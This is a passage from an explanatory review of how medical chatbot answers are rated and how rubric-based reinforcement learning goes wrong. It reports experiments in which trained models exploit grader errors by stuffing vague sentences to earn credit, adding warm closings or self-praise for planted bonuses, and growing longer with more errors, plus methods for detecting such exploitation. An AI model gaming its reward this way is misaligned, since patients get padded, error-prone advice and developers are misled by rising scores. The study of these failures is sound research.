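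Among longer answers, the link between length and higher ratings can disappear or reverse. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (2026), three chatbots wrote answers averaging 294 to 462 words about recovery from back surgery. Experts rated the longer answers slightly lower for completeness (a correlation of −0.22) and quality (−0.24), and length was unrelated to accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that word count did not explain the chatbot's higher overall ratings. Among the clinicians' answers, each additional 100 words was associated with an empathy rating about a quarter of a point lower.

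But *Reliability, Quality, and Readability of Freely Available Large Language Models* (2026) tested advice to surgeons on perforated ulcers and found that reliability scores still rose with length, even though one chatbot averaged about 3,000 words. The researchers attribute this to greater clinical depth. They used mDISCERN, a short checklist for judging health information, which may favour long texts for the same reason that rubrics do.

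The relation between length and rating seems to depend on how long the answers already are and on what the raters have to score. A reward model fitted mostly to ratings of short replies would therefore be prone to extremal failure, even if the surgeons or patients who gave them made no mistakes.

### People and language models as raters

Language models may be more susceptible to length than people are. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six Rwandan clinicians with five language models. All of them scored answers to community health workers' questions on eleven criteria, including accuracy, harm and irrelevant content. The answers came from five other models and from local clinicians. For each extra standard deviation of length, the odds of a higher score rose by these factors:

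| Rater | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 |
| Human clinicians | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 |

The researchers had told the models not to let length influence their scores. Every model except GPT-5 was also more lenient than the clinicians about irrelevant content, but the models showed no such leniency about missing information. A model trained against raters like these would lose more by leaving something out than by adding something useless.

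Even the clinicians' small slope could matter in training. If a Bradley–Terry reward model learned an odds ratio of exactly 1.20, and none of it reflected better content, an answer three standard deviations longer than average would beat an equally good answer of average length 63% of the time. With Gemini's ratio of 3.38, it would win 97% of the time.

The assumption that none of the slope reflects content is surely too strong. Williams and colleagues suggest that the clinicians might prefer longer answers because they like comprehensive ones, and a community health worker may well need a comprehensive answer. The clinicians also had a much larger bias toward answers written by humans. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as great when a human had written the answer.

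### Holding the content fixed

Researchers can separate a preference for length from a preference for content only by changing one and keeping the other fixed. In the medical comparisons above, the longer replies also differed from the shorter ones in facts, layout and tone. Participants in *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (2026) preferred a long, structured AI reply to a much shorter human one, and the largest difference was in how appropriate they found the length. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the AI communicated better or just wrote more.

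*Peer reviews of peer reviews* (2025), a randomised trial outside medicine, held the content fixed. It compared one review of each of ten scientific papers with a longer version that was no more informative. The longer version repeated the summary in other sections, turned headings into opening sentences and spelled out the multiple-choice answers. The 458 evaluators, who knew the field and had not seen the original reviews, rated the padded reviews higher for quality. These were scientists judging a kind of text they write themselves, so expertise alone doesn't seem to protect against the effect. Physicians might still react differently to a padded answer about chest pain, because delay could harm the patient. The same design would work for medical answers if researchers padded a correct reply with restatements and showed each version to different physicians.

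Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, tested whether the stated author changes how people rate the same medical answer. They reused 65 of the questions that Ayers and colleagues had collected, with both the physicians' and ChatGPT's answers. Each of 1,454 Americans read one question and one answer. Some were told that a physician had written the answer and others that a chatbot had, regardless of the truth. When ChatGPT's answers were attributed to a physician rather than a chatbot, their empathy rating rose from 3.30 to 3.65 out of 5, trust rose from 3.58 to 3.94, and even the rating for quality of information rose from 3.94 to 4.19.

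One weakness is that the researchers excluded about 1,000 of the people they had recruited, including anyone who misremembered the stated author. The groups told that the author was a chatbot were about half as large as the others, so the exclusions may have left the groups with different sorts of people. The experiment is still good evidence that a rating of information quality can depend on something other than the information. A developer can remove this influence by hiding the author's name, but a chatbot can also write in a way that makes readers think of a physician.

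### Empathy and the halo effect

A *halo effect* occurs when a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. In medical ratings, a kind or well-organised answer may seem more accurate than it is.

Ruben and colleagues examined what made ChatGPT's answers seem empathetic. Research assistants who did not know who had written each answer scored it on 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). ChatGPT's answers scored higher than the physicians' on validating the patient's feelings (1.81 against 1.19) and on structure (2.04 against 1.29), and slightly higher on praising the patient for seeking help (1.26 against 1.09). The physicians' answers seemed far more hurried (2.42 against 1.11). For ChatGPT's answers, a group of features that included validation, reassurance and praise predicted higher empathy ratings, as did an unhurried, collaborative tone. The coded features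 together explained 22% of the variation in empathy ratings for ChatGPT's answers and 62% for the physicians'.

The researchers suggest that medical students could learn from such phrasing, and they may be right. But a patient learns less from a sentence like "It's understandable that you're feeling anxious" when it comes from a program that can add it to every reply.

In the same experiment, ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the ratings of empathy almost exactly. In the diabetes study by Skjervold and colleagues, ratings of knowledge and helpfulness had a correlation above 0.80. A halo effect would produce both results, but so would some answers being better all round. Neither team checked the answers for accuracy, which might have shown which explanation was right.

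Raters can sometimes judge empathy and usefulness separately. Richter and colleagues describe a Chinese study of questions about autism in which ChatGPT scored highest for empathy, but the evaluators found the physicians' answers slightly more useful. The evaluators preferred a physician's answer in 46.9% of cases and ChatGPT's in 34.9%.

Richter and colleagues pooled four studies and found that AI replies scored 1.02 standard deviations higher for empathy than physicians' replies, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.60. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the average AI reply would be rated more empathetic than about 85% of the physicians' replies. The results varied considerably, and Richter and colleagues attribute most of the variation to real differences rather than chance. One study, on inflammatory bowel disease, found practically no difference. All four studies concerned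 written exchanges, and none was a randomised trial.

Patients value kindness, so it is reasonable to give kind answers a higher mark for it. For training purposes, this becomes a mistake if the higher mark makes up for a missed emergency, or if kindness also raises the mark for accuracy.

### Errors that raters miss

A rating can penalise an error only if the rater notices it. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) had patients and physicians judge answers from ChatGPT and from a German website's specialists to 100 questions from the site. Overall, the physicians found ChatGPT's answers more correct and less often harmful than the specialists', and the patients also preferred ChatGPT's. But according to Richter and colleagues, the physicians considered a small number of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, and the patients could not identify these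 and rated them highly.

Physicians miss errors too when they read quickly. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and each was missed by at least 13 physicians. The medical information service epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics.

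This simulation tested editing, and a physician grading an answer would probably read it more critically. The simulation also did not compare long drafts with short ones, so the four errors provide little evidence about the effect of length. An error is probably harder to spot in the ninth paragraph than in the first, but these results cannot confirm it.

Experts do catch errors in some settings. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers with physicians' answers to difficult questions about drug treatment, which health professionals, mostly physicians, had submitted. The evaluators found factual errors three to eight times as often in ChatGPT's answers and rated the quality of its information markedly lower, even though it wrote fluently. Ratings from evaluators like these would make a much better training signal than patients' ratings, but they take far more expert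 time.

### How far physicians agree

Disagreement among physicians also limits what a reward model can learn. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Most cases had two judges, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would disagree on about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but the judgment was not easy even with a yes-or-no criterion.

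Only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts came from some physicians being stricter than others, and 15.8% came from differences between criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas overstate case-by-case disagreement by treating the remaining 81.8% as a measure of it. Their statistical model had no term for the individual answer, so some of that 81.8% must reflect real differences in whether answers met the criterion.

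The odds that physicians disagreed in their ratings were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Developers could therefore get more consistent ratings by giving physicians conversations with more context.

Agreement also varies with what physicians are judging. In the study by Guo and colleagues, differences between the answers accounted for only 8.7% of the variation in individual specialists' marks for accuracy, compared with 32.4% for empathy. By the standard formula for averaging raters, a reliability of 0.7 would require about 25 specialists for accuracy but only about five for empathy. Some of this gap may arise because most answers were fairly accurate, and so differed less in accuracy. Even so, a reward model fitted to such ratings would learn to recognize empathetic answers much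 sooner than accurate ones.

More ratings would reduce the effect of disagreement between raters, but not the effect of a preference they share. Borgohain and Mariathas found that an answer's length did not predict whether physicians would disagree about it. That finding does not rule out a shared preference for long answers, because physicians who all favour length could still agree.

None of these researchers trained a model on the ratings they collected. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT and GPT-4o partly on human preferences, so similar ratings may have contributed to the long, sympathetic replies in these studies. The prompt may have contributed just as much, since GPT-4o wrote about as briefly as the professionals when Skjervold and colleagues told it to be concise. To find out what training contributes, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it.

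## Training experiments: models that learn the grader's mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues made such a before-and-after comparison in May 2026, training with rubrics rather than ratings. One grader supplied the reward, and three stronger graders also scored the answers throughout training. If the training grader's score keeps rising while the other scores stall, the model is learning to give answers that the training grader wrongly accepts.

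### One grader for training, three for checking

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, trained on 12,519 medical prompts from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. Training used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt and a light KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$). The two runs differed only in the grader, which was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, in one run and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in the other. At regular intervals, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's answers to 300 evaluation prompts, using the same instructions as the training grader.

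To choose the two training graders, the researchers compared seven candidates with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 medical prompts.

| Grader | Wrongly credited (% of all criteria) | Wrongly rejected (% of all criteria) | Share of credit that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 4.8 | 3.2 | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 16% |
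| GPT-5-mini | 7.7 | 1.4 | 21% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7 | 2.9 | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 10.3 | 6.8 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 56% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the answers really met 30% of the criteria, about the untrained model's level. Even with a false-positive rate of 10.3%, nearly a third of the credit from GPT-4o-mini would be wrong before training began, because a small model fails most criteria and the grader has many chances to give false credit and few to give true credit.

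### How closely graders match physicians

The panel also consists of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria. They used macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The panel was therefore no closer to the experts than GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader. The panel is useful as a check because training never rewarded the model for exploiting the panel's own mistakes. Mistakes that the panel shares with the training grader would still go unnoticed.

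A developer who chooses a grader by its overall agreement with physicians may pick one that is easy to exploit. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five graders with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench judgments. Where the physicians agreed with one another, they marked 85% of the criteria as met, so a program that always answered "met" would be right 85% of the time. Llama-4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement, at 88.7%, but it accepted 55% of the criteria that physicians had marked as not met, so it is probably the easiest of the five to exploit. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 32% of those criteria. GPT-5 accepted 18%, but it also rejected 30% of the criteria that physicians had marked as met.

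GPT-OSS-120B looks much worse here than in the comparison with the panel, probably in part because these judgments used HealthBench's 34 predefined criteria, which are general. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that graders agree with one another far more on criteria written for a specific question than on general ones.

Physicians also disagree with one another too often to settle finer differences between graders. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that the grader Gemma-4-31B matched individual physicians slightly better than they matched one another, with a macro-F1 of 0.698 against 0.672 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual grader, reached 0.707 when *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated OpenAI's check. The two graders agree with physicians about equally well, yet Gemma-4-31B scored one model 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard than OpenAI had reported, a difference larger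 than the gain from many training runs.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measure how much of the apparent progress is false. They take the criteria that the training grader newly credits during a stretch of training and count how many of them the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{newly credited criteria that all three panel graders reject}}{\text{all newly credited criteria}}$$

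Suppose the training grader credits 200 criteria that it did not credit before. All three panel graders reject 90 of them, all three accept 80, and they disagree about the other 30. The exploitation rate is 90/200, or 45%. Disputed criteria do not count as exploited, which makes the measure conservative.

Under the weak grader, the share of gains that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% with no trend. Some of the rise under the weak grader could have happened without the model getting better at exploiting it, because the false share would also grow if real improvements became rarer while false credits continued at a steady pace.

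The researchers also tested both runs on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The run with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost a quarter of its gain, but the loss calculated from their own figures is about a fifth. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with learned reward models. The effect was mild here, since the final model still scored well above the untrained one. The run with the strong grader kept almost all of its gain.

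Larger models also exploited the weak grader more as training went on. When the researchers repeated the weak-grader run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, though the larger models earned higher scores from the panel. The 32-billion-parameter model's run was shorter, and its panel score was at its highest when the run ended at step 400, so that run shows growing exploitation but no fall in quality.

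Each setting had only one training run, and the reported confidence intervals cover the choice of test prompts but not the randomness of training. A repeat could peak earlier or later. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) partly replicates the experiment with newer Qwen3 models, again using RubricHub's medical prompts and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost twenty times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so it was used only every 20 steps. On HealthBench Hard, the stronger grader's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%.

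Models with 4 and 1.7 billion parameters declined slightly more. Comparing the best single checkpoint with a later average exaggerates these declines somewhat. The two papers share a co-author, training data and a weak grader, so the replication is not fully independent.

Yang and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step to keep the model from relying on any one criterion. With about half the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1%, but its peak hardly changed. The model could still exploit the grader's errors, and GPT-4o-mini scored its late answers about 38 points higher than the stronger grader did.

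### Three kinds of grader mistake

To find out what the weak grader was getting wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the false credits and write one sentence about each, naming the requirement that the grader had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted the sentences. The false credits were concentrated in three kinds of mistake, which these invented examples illustrate with the message about a feverish baby:

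| Mistake | Criterion | Sentence that wrongly earns the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | Says what temperature counts as a fever and how to measure it | "A fever is 38 °C or higher." |
| Crediting content that the answer never states | Says that a baby under three months with a fever must be seen the same day | "Young babies can become ill quickly, so watch yours closely." |
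| Accepting a related topic in place of the exact claim | Says that the paracetamol dose depends on the baby's weight | "Paracetamol can help if you use it carefully." |

The first mistake violates the grader's instructions, under which a criterion with several parts counts only if the answer meets all of them. The second may be the most dangerous for a patient. A grader that already has the correct advice, that the baby must be seen, can read it into a sentence about watching closely, but a parent may take the same sentence as permission to wait.

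All three mistakes let a model raise its reward through criterion stuffing. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the model knows enough to meet three properly. It adds one vague sentence about each of the other seven. If the grader credits a vague sentence 40% of the time, the expected reward rises from 0.30 to 0.58. Properly explaining one more criterion would add only 0.10, and it requires knowledge the model may not have. If the grader credits vague sentences only 5% of the time, stuffing raises the expected reward to 0.335.

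The 40% can also grow, because some vague sentences pass and others do not, and over many training steps the model drifts towards wording that the grader accepts. The answer lengths fit this account. By the end of training, answers had grown to 4.1 times their original length under the weak grader and 2.8 times under the strong one. But stuffing is not the only possible reason for the difference, and the growth under the strong grader needs another explanation.

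### Why the error rate does not predict the damage

For *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained small models on sums of decimal numbers and deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect checker, to see how different errors affect training. When the errors were random, training took longer but mostly reached a similar level to training without errors. The same happened when the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

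The model's accuracy suffered lasting damage when the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then worked through the sum as usual. Because these answers earned the reward whether or not they were right, accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% under the perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation computer code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. The checker's false-positive rate can be very low at the start of such a run because the untrained model seldom uses the word.

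Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, similarly conclude from 58 studies of grader and checker errors that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models, though. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, as did all the medical experiments described here.

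### CHERRL: planting a known bias

With a real grader, nobody knows in advance which mistakes a model will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting one. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the ordinary rubric score whenever an answer has a chosen feature:

$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{rubric}} + \alpha\,b$$

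Here $b$ is 1 if a second grader detects the feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, normally 0.5. At that size, an answer that meets half its rubric and has the feature scores as much as one that meets the full rubric without it. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the model starts to gain the bonus at the expense of its rubric score.

Four runs trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, each with a different bonus. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, and a separate run without a bonus raised its score to 47.4.

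| Feature that earns the bonus | Step at which exploitation began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| A warm or reassuring closing | 68 | 43.2 |
| A stock closing phrase such as "feel free to ask" | 91 | 44.4 |
| Praise of the answer itself | 460 | 36.1 |
| A rigid format | Never | Not reported |

The bonus for a warm closing wiped out nearly all the benefit of training, and the bonus for self-praise left the model worse than before training. Once exploitation began, the share of answers with the stock closing phrase rose from 20% to 60% in only 18 steps.

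Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in good and poor answers over the first 60 steps, looking for an early sign of which bonuses the model would find first. Warm closings were about equally common in both. The odds of self-praise in good answers were just over half those in poor ones, so the ordinary rubric score discouraged it. Across the three medical runs with exploitation and three others on instruction following, features associated with good answers tended to be exploited sooner.

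Six runs of one small model cannot establish a rule. How common a feature was to begin with may matter just as much, and the researchers suggest that the model never found the format bonus because rigid formats are rare in medical answers. If the pattern holds, a grader that rewards vague safety warnings is a greater risk than one that rewards gibberish, because good medical answers also contain warnings.

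CHERRL shows how quickly a model can learn to exploit a simple grader flaw that gives a large reward. It can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are in real graders, whose mistakes vary by criterion and usually give the model only part of the score.

### Noticing exploitation in time

A developer who has only the weak grader needs another way to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the *self-internalization gap*, which requires no grader. They show the model the rubric, ask it to write an answer, and record the average log-probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. They then remove the rubric and compute the average for the same answer from the question alone. If the average is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the gap is 0.6. A shrinking gap means the model is learning to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

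This only works if the answers the model writes while seeing the rubric are good, at least by the rubric's standards. Before training, the panel gave these answers 0.75, compared with 0.25 for the model's ordinary answers, and their score stayed high throughout training. Seeing the rubric makes a high score easier to get, because many criteria spell out the fact that the answer should state.

Under the weak grader, the gap shrank until about the point where the panel's score peaked, then widened again. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the gap was smallest at the same checkpoint where the panel's score peaked. For the largest model, it was smallest 75 steps earlier. The checkpoint with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the best checkpoint on the panel's score, whereas the one chosen by training reward scored between 0.45 and 1.81 points below it. Choosing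 by the gap works well in these runs, but the improvement is small. The method also relies on the rubric to define a good answer, and in the same experiments judges without the rubric mostly preferred the base model, even to one trained with the strong grader.

Another approach is to search the training records for suspicious changes. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads answers from different stages of training, forms a hypothesis about what has changed and measures how often that change occurs. The agent could see the total score but not the planted bonus. It detected exploitation in all six runs, and on the medical runs its estimate of when exploitation began was within seven training steps of the researchers' estimate. A simpler monitor, which read the model's reasoning and answers one step at a time, missed the exploitation in all three medical runs. A friendly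 closing sentence looks suspicious only when nearly every answer has one. Because the model exploited the bonus in all six runs, the test did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

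## Training experiments: higher rubric scores, worse answers

A stronger grader removed most of the false credit, but the answers still got worse when judged without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the base model's answers to 500 test prompts with those of the final model from the medical run that used the strong grader. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models that had checked the training grader, judged every pair with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't.

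### The same judges with and without the rubric

The three models judged without a rubric, reading only the question and the two answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. They judged each pair in both orders so that neither answer gained from coming first. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, which the model being tested had not trained on.

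| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Each of the three judges preferred the base model on 68% to 73% of prompts, so the result does not depend on one company's judge model. Safety barely changed. The trained model's answers were more complete, but padding and errors outweighed this in the judges' comparisons.

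The rubric result barely predicted which answer the rubric-free judges preferred. Both methods produced a clear winner in 432 of the 500 pairs. Among these, the rubric-free judges preferred the trained model in 18% of the pairs it won on the rubric (69 of 373) and 14% of the pairs it lost (8 of 59).

The rubric was more informative on HealthBench questions, where the corresponding figures were 51% and 26%. This may be because physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but the trained model's answers to these questions were also less bloated.

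Grader quality still mattered. The overall rating fell by about 2.3 points in the run with the weak grader and by about 1 point in the run with the strong one. Better grading therefore removed roughly half of the decline, and the rest needs a different explanation.

### Rubrics list what to include better than what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from the rubrics. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria, about 26 per question, by what the grader has to check. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

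The imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list what a good reply should contain more easily than the ways it could go wrong. For the message about a feverish baby, the list could include the temperature that counts as a fever, the signs of dehydration and the age below which a doctor must see the baby. But a reply could also give the wrong dose, recommend an adult medicine, describe a rare disease at frightening length, or put the urgent advice after a long discussion of thermometers, and the writer can anticipate a few such faults at most.

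This rewards extra material even when some of it is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an additional sentence has a 30% chance of meeting a presence criterion and a 10% chance of containing an error, and that the rubric penalises only one in five errors. If all criteria have equal weight, the sentence gains 0.30 of a criterion on average and loses 0.02, so a model that maximises the reward keeps adding such sentences.

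The training results fit this account. Weighted by points, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given the weights, the first change added about 13.4 percentage points to the rubric score and the second removed less than 0.2. Even a drop in absence criteria from 51.6% to 30% would have lowered the score by less than two percentage points.

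Among criteria about medical content, scores rose more where the requirement was looser, by 23.4 points for mentioning a topic, 18.1 for listing several items and 12.5 for stating a specific fact. Criteria that ask for a safety disclaimer also count as presence criteria, and a stock sentence can satisfy them. The differences between the three gains are weaker evidence than they look, because the looser criteria started higher and all three groups rose by 60% to 67% of their starting level.

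Adding a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" may not fix the problem. Satisfaction of criteria that check correctness rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, but factual correctness ratings from the same three models, judging without the rubric, fell by 0.85 points. The two measures also moved in opposite directions on HealthBench questions. A grader checking 26 criteria may give less attention to a general question about accuracy than a judge specifically instructed to assess it.

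### Longer answers with more errors

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It also contained more factual claims and more incorrect claims.

To connect these changes to the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues followed 200 prompts through eight stages of training. They subtracted each prompt's average so that they compared earlier and later answers to the same question. Simply pooling the answers would have made high scores appear to go with accuracy, because hard questions produce both low rubric scores and many errors. The table gives the within-prompt correlations; those for length come from a larger set of 500 prompts.

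| As satisfaction rises for | Length | All claims | Incorrect claims | Share of claims that are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence criteria | +0.53 | +0.44 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence criteria | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

As the last column shows, meeting more presence criteria was associated with more errors per answer, but not with a higher share of wrong claims. The rubric-free judges are instructed to rate factual correctness by the number of errors, with one or two corresponding to a 5, three or four to a 3, and five or more to a 1. The rating can therefore fall even if the error rate stays the same. If a tenth of the claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains two errors and would get a 5, while an answer with 50 claims contains five and would get a 1.

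The number of errors still matters to the patient, because one wrong dose is dangerous however many correct sentences surround it. But the evidence does not suggest that training damaged the model's medical knowledge. After training, its answers contained more claims that were about as reliable as before, and much of the added material was unnecessary.

### Testing the proposed cause

Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the decline as correlational. Presence scores, length and claim counts all rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together over eight checkpoints will correlate, even if neither causes the other. Subtracting each prompt's average does not remove a trend that all prompts share.

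The researchers note that every effect was milder on HealthBench and consider this consistent with its more balanced rubrics. More balanced rubrics could explain the smaller rise in the rubric score, but they cannot explain the smaller fall in the rubric-free ratings, because the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw them. A likelier reason for the smaller fall is that answers to HealthBench questions grew only from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

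A proper test would change the balance during training. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Eat Your Precision*, while developing a reward that also penalizes unneeded content. They used the same base model and medical prompts but a different grader. The model trained on the ordinary rubric reward beat the base model in only 3.1% of rubric-free comparisons, an even more lopsided reversal. The researchers then had a language model raise the weights of the absence criteria and trained again. The win rate rose to 8.5%, but on HealthBench questions it fell slightly, from 7.1% to 6.3%.

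So the relative weights of the criteria are probably not the main problem. Penalizing the faults a rubric names more heavily does nothing about the faults it leaves out, and this result is compatible with those omitted faults making the answers worse. It is also compatible with the rival explanation in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, that the problem comes from adding up separately scored criteria.

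### Why HealthBench kept rising

The rubric-free judges marked down the same run that gained about ten points on HealthBench. Like the training reward, HealthBench is a rubric made up mostly of presence criteria, so it misses much the same faults. A developer who relied on it would have released the final model with some confidence.

*When Rubrics Fail* tested how well HealthBench's rubrics detect clinical errors. The researchers took answers by OpenAI's model o3 to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert a single clinical error, from a list of 13 types, into a copy of each. They then scored both versions with the rubrics. The most common outcome was a tie. Counting ties as half a win, the original answers had a win rate of 59.9%, where chance would be 50%.

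Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, examined a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the management. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that the reviewers agreed about most and the rubrics detected worst. The rubrics were better at catching advice to wait when the patient needed care, because rubric writers often foresee that mistake and write a criterion for it.

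The errors were planted in a strong model's answers, and nobody trained a model on the scores. But the experiment shows that a model could add a wrong threshold to its answer, earn the points for discussing the topic, and usually lose none on HealthBench for the error. The ten-point rise still has some meaning, because the trained model's answers contained more of what physicians had asked for, and the rubric-free judges also rated them more complete.

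### How far to trust the rubric-free judges

The evidence that the answers got worse also depends on language models' judgments. If those models rate answers higher just for being short, the reversal shows little about quality.

Most evidence on model judges does not show a preference for shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models clearly favoured the padded version, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and only Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the concise one. When the longer answer really was more complete, all five usually chose it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judges on general questions and found almost no length bias. Neither study focuses on medicine, but *Reliability without Validity* evaluated two of the panel's three models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A built-in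 bias towards brevity is therefore an unlikely explanation, especially for three judges from different companies.

The judges' instructions are a more serious concern. Two of the five qualities, conciseness and relevance, penalise extra material, and only completeness favours it. The prompt also has the judges score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it means the researchers had already told the judges how to weigh completeness against accuracy, which is the trade-off in question.

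Results from Ryu and colleagues suggest that the wording of the comparison prompt can determine which model wins. Two of their experimental models wrote answers of about 6,700 characters, longer than those of Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model. These models beat the base model in 20.7% and 14.3% of comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt, but in 88.6% and 65.2% under a different prompt that some of Mahmoud's co-authors had used in an earlier paper. Ryu and colleagues had trained both models with extra criteria meant to discourage unneeded or wrong content, so their answers may have been better than those of an ordinary rubric-trained model. They did not report the ordinary model's results under the second prompt, which would be the most relevant figure here.

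The result can depend just as much on the choice of judge. In the medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, both judges usually preferred the untrained model despite its lower rubric scores, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In the science runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in only 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%.

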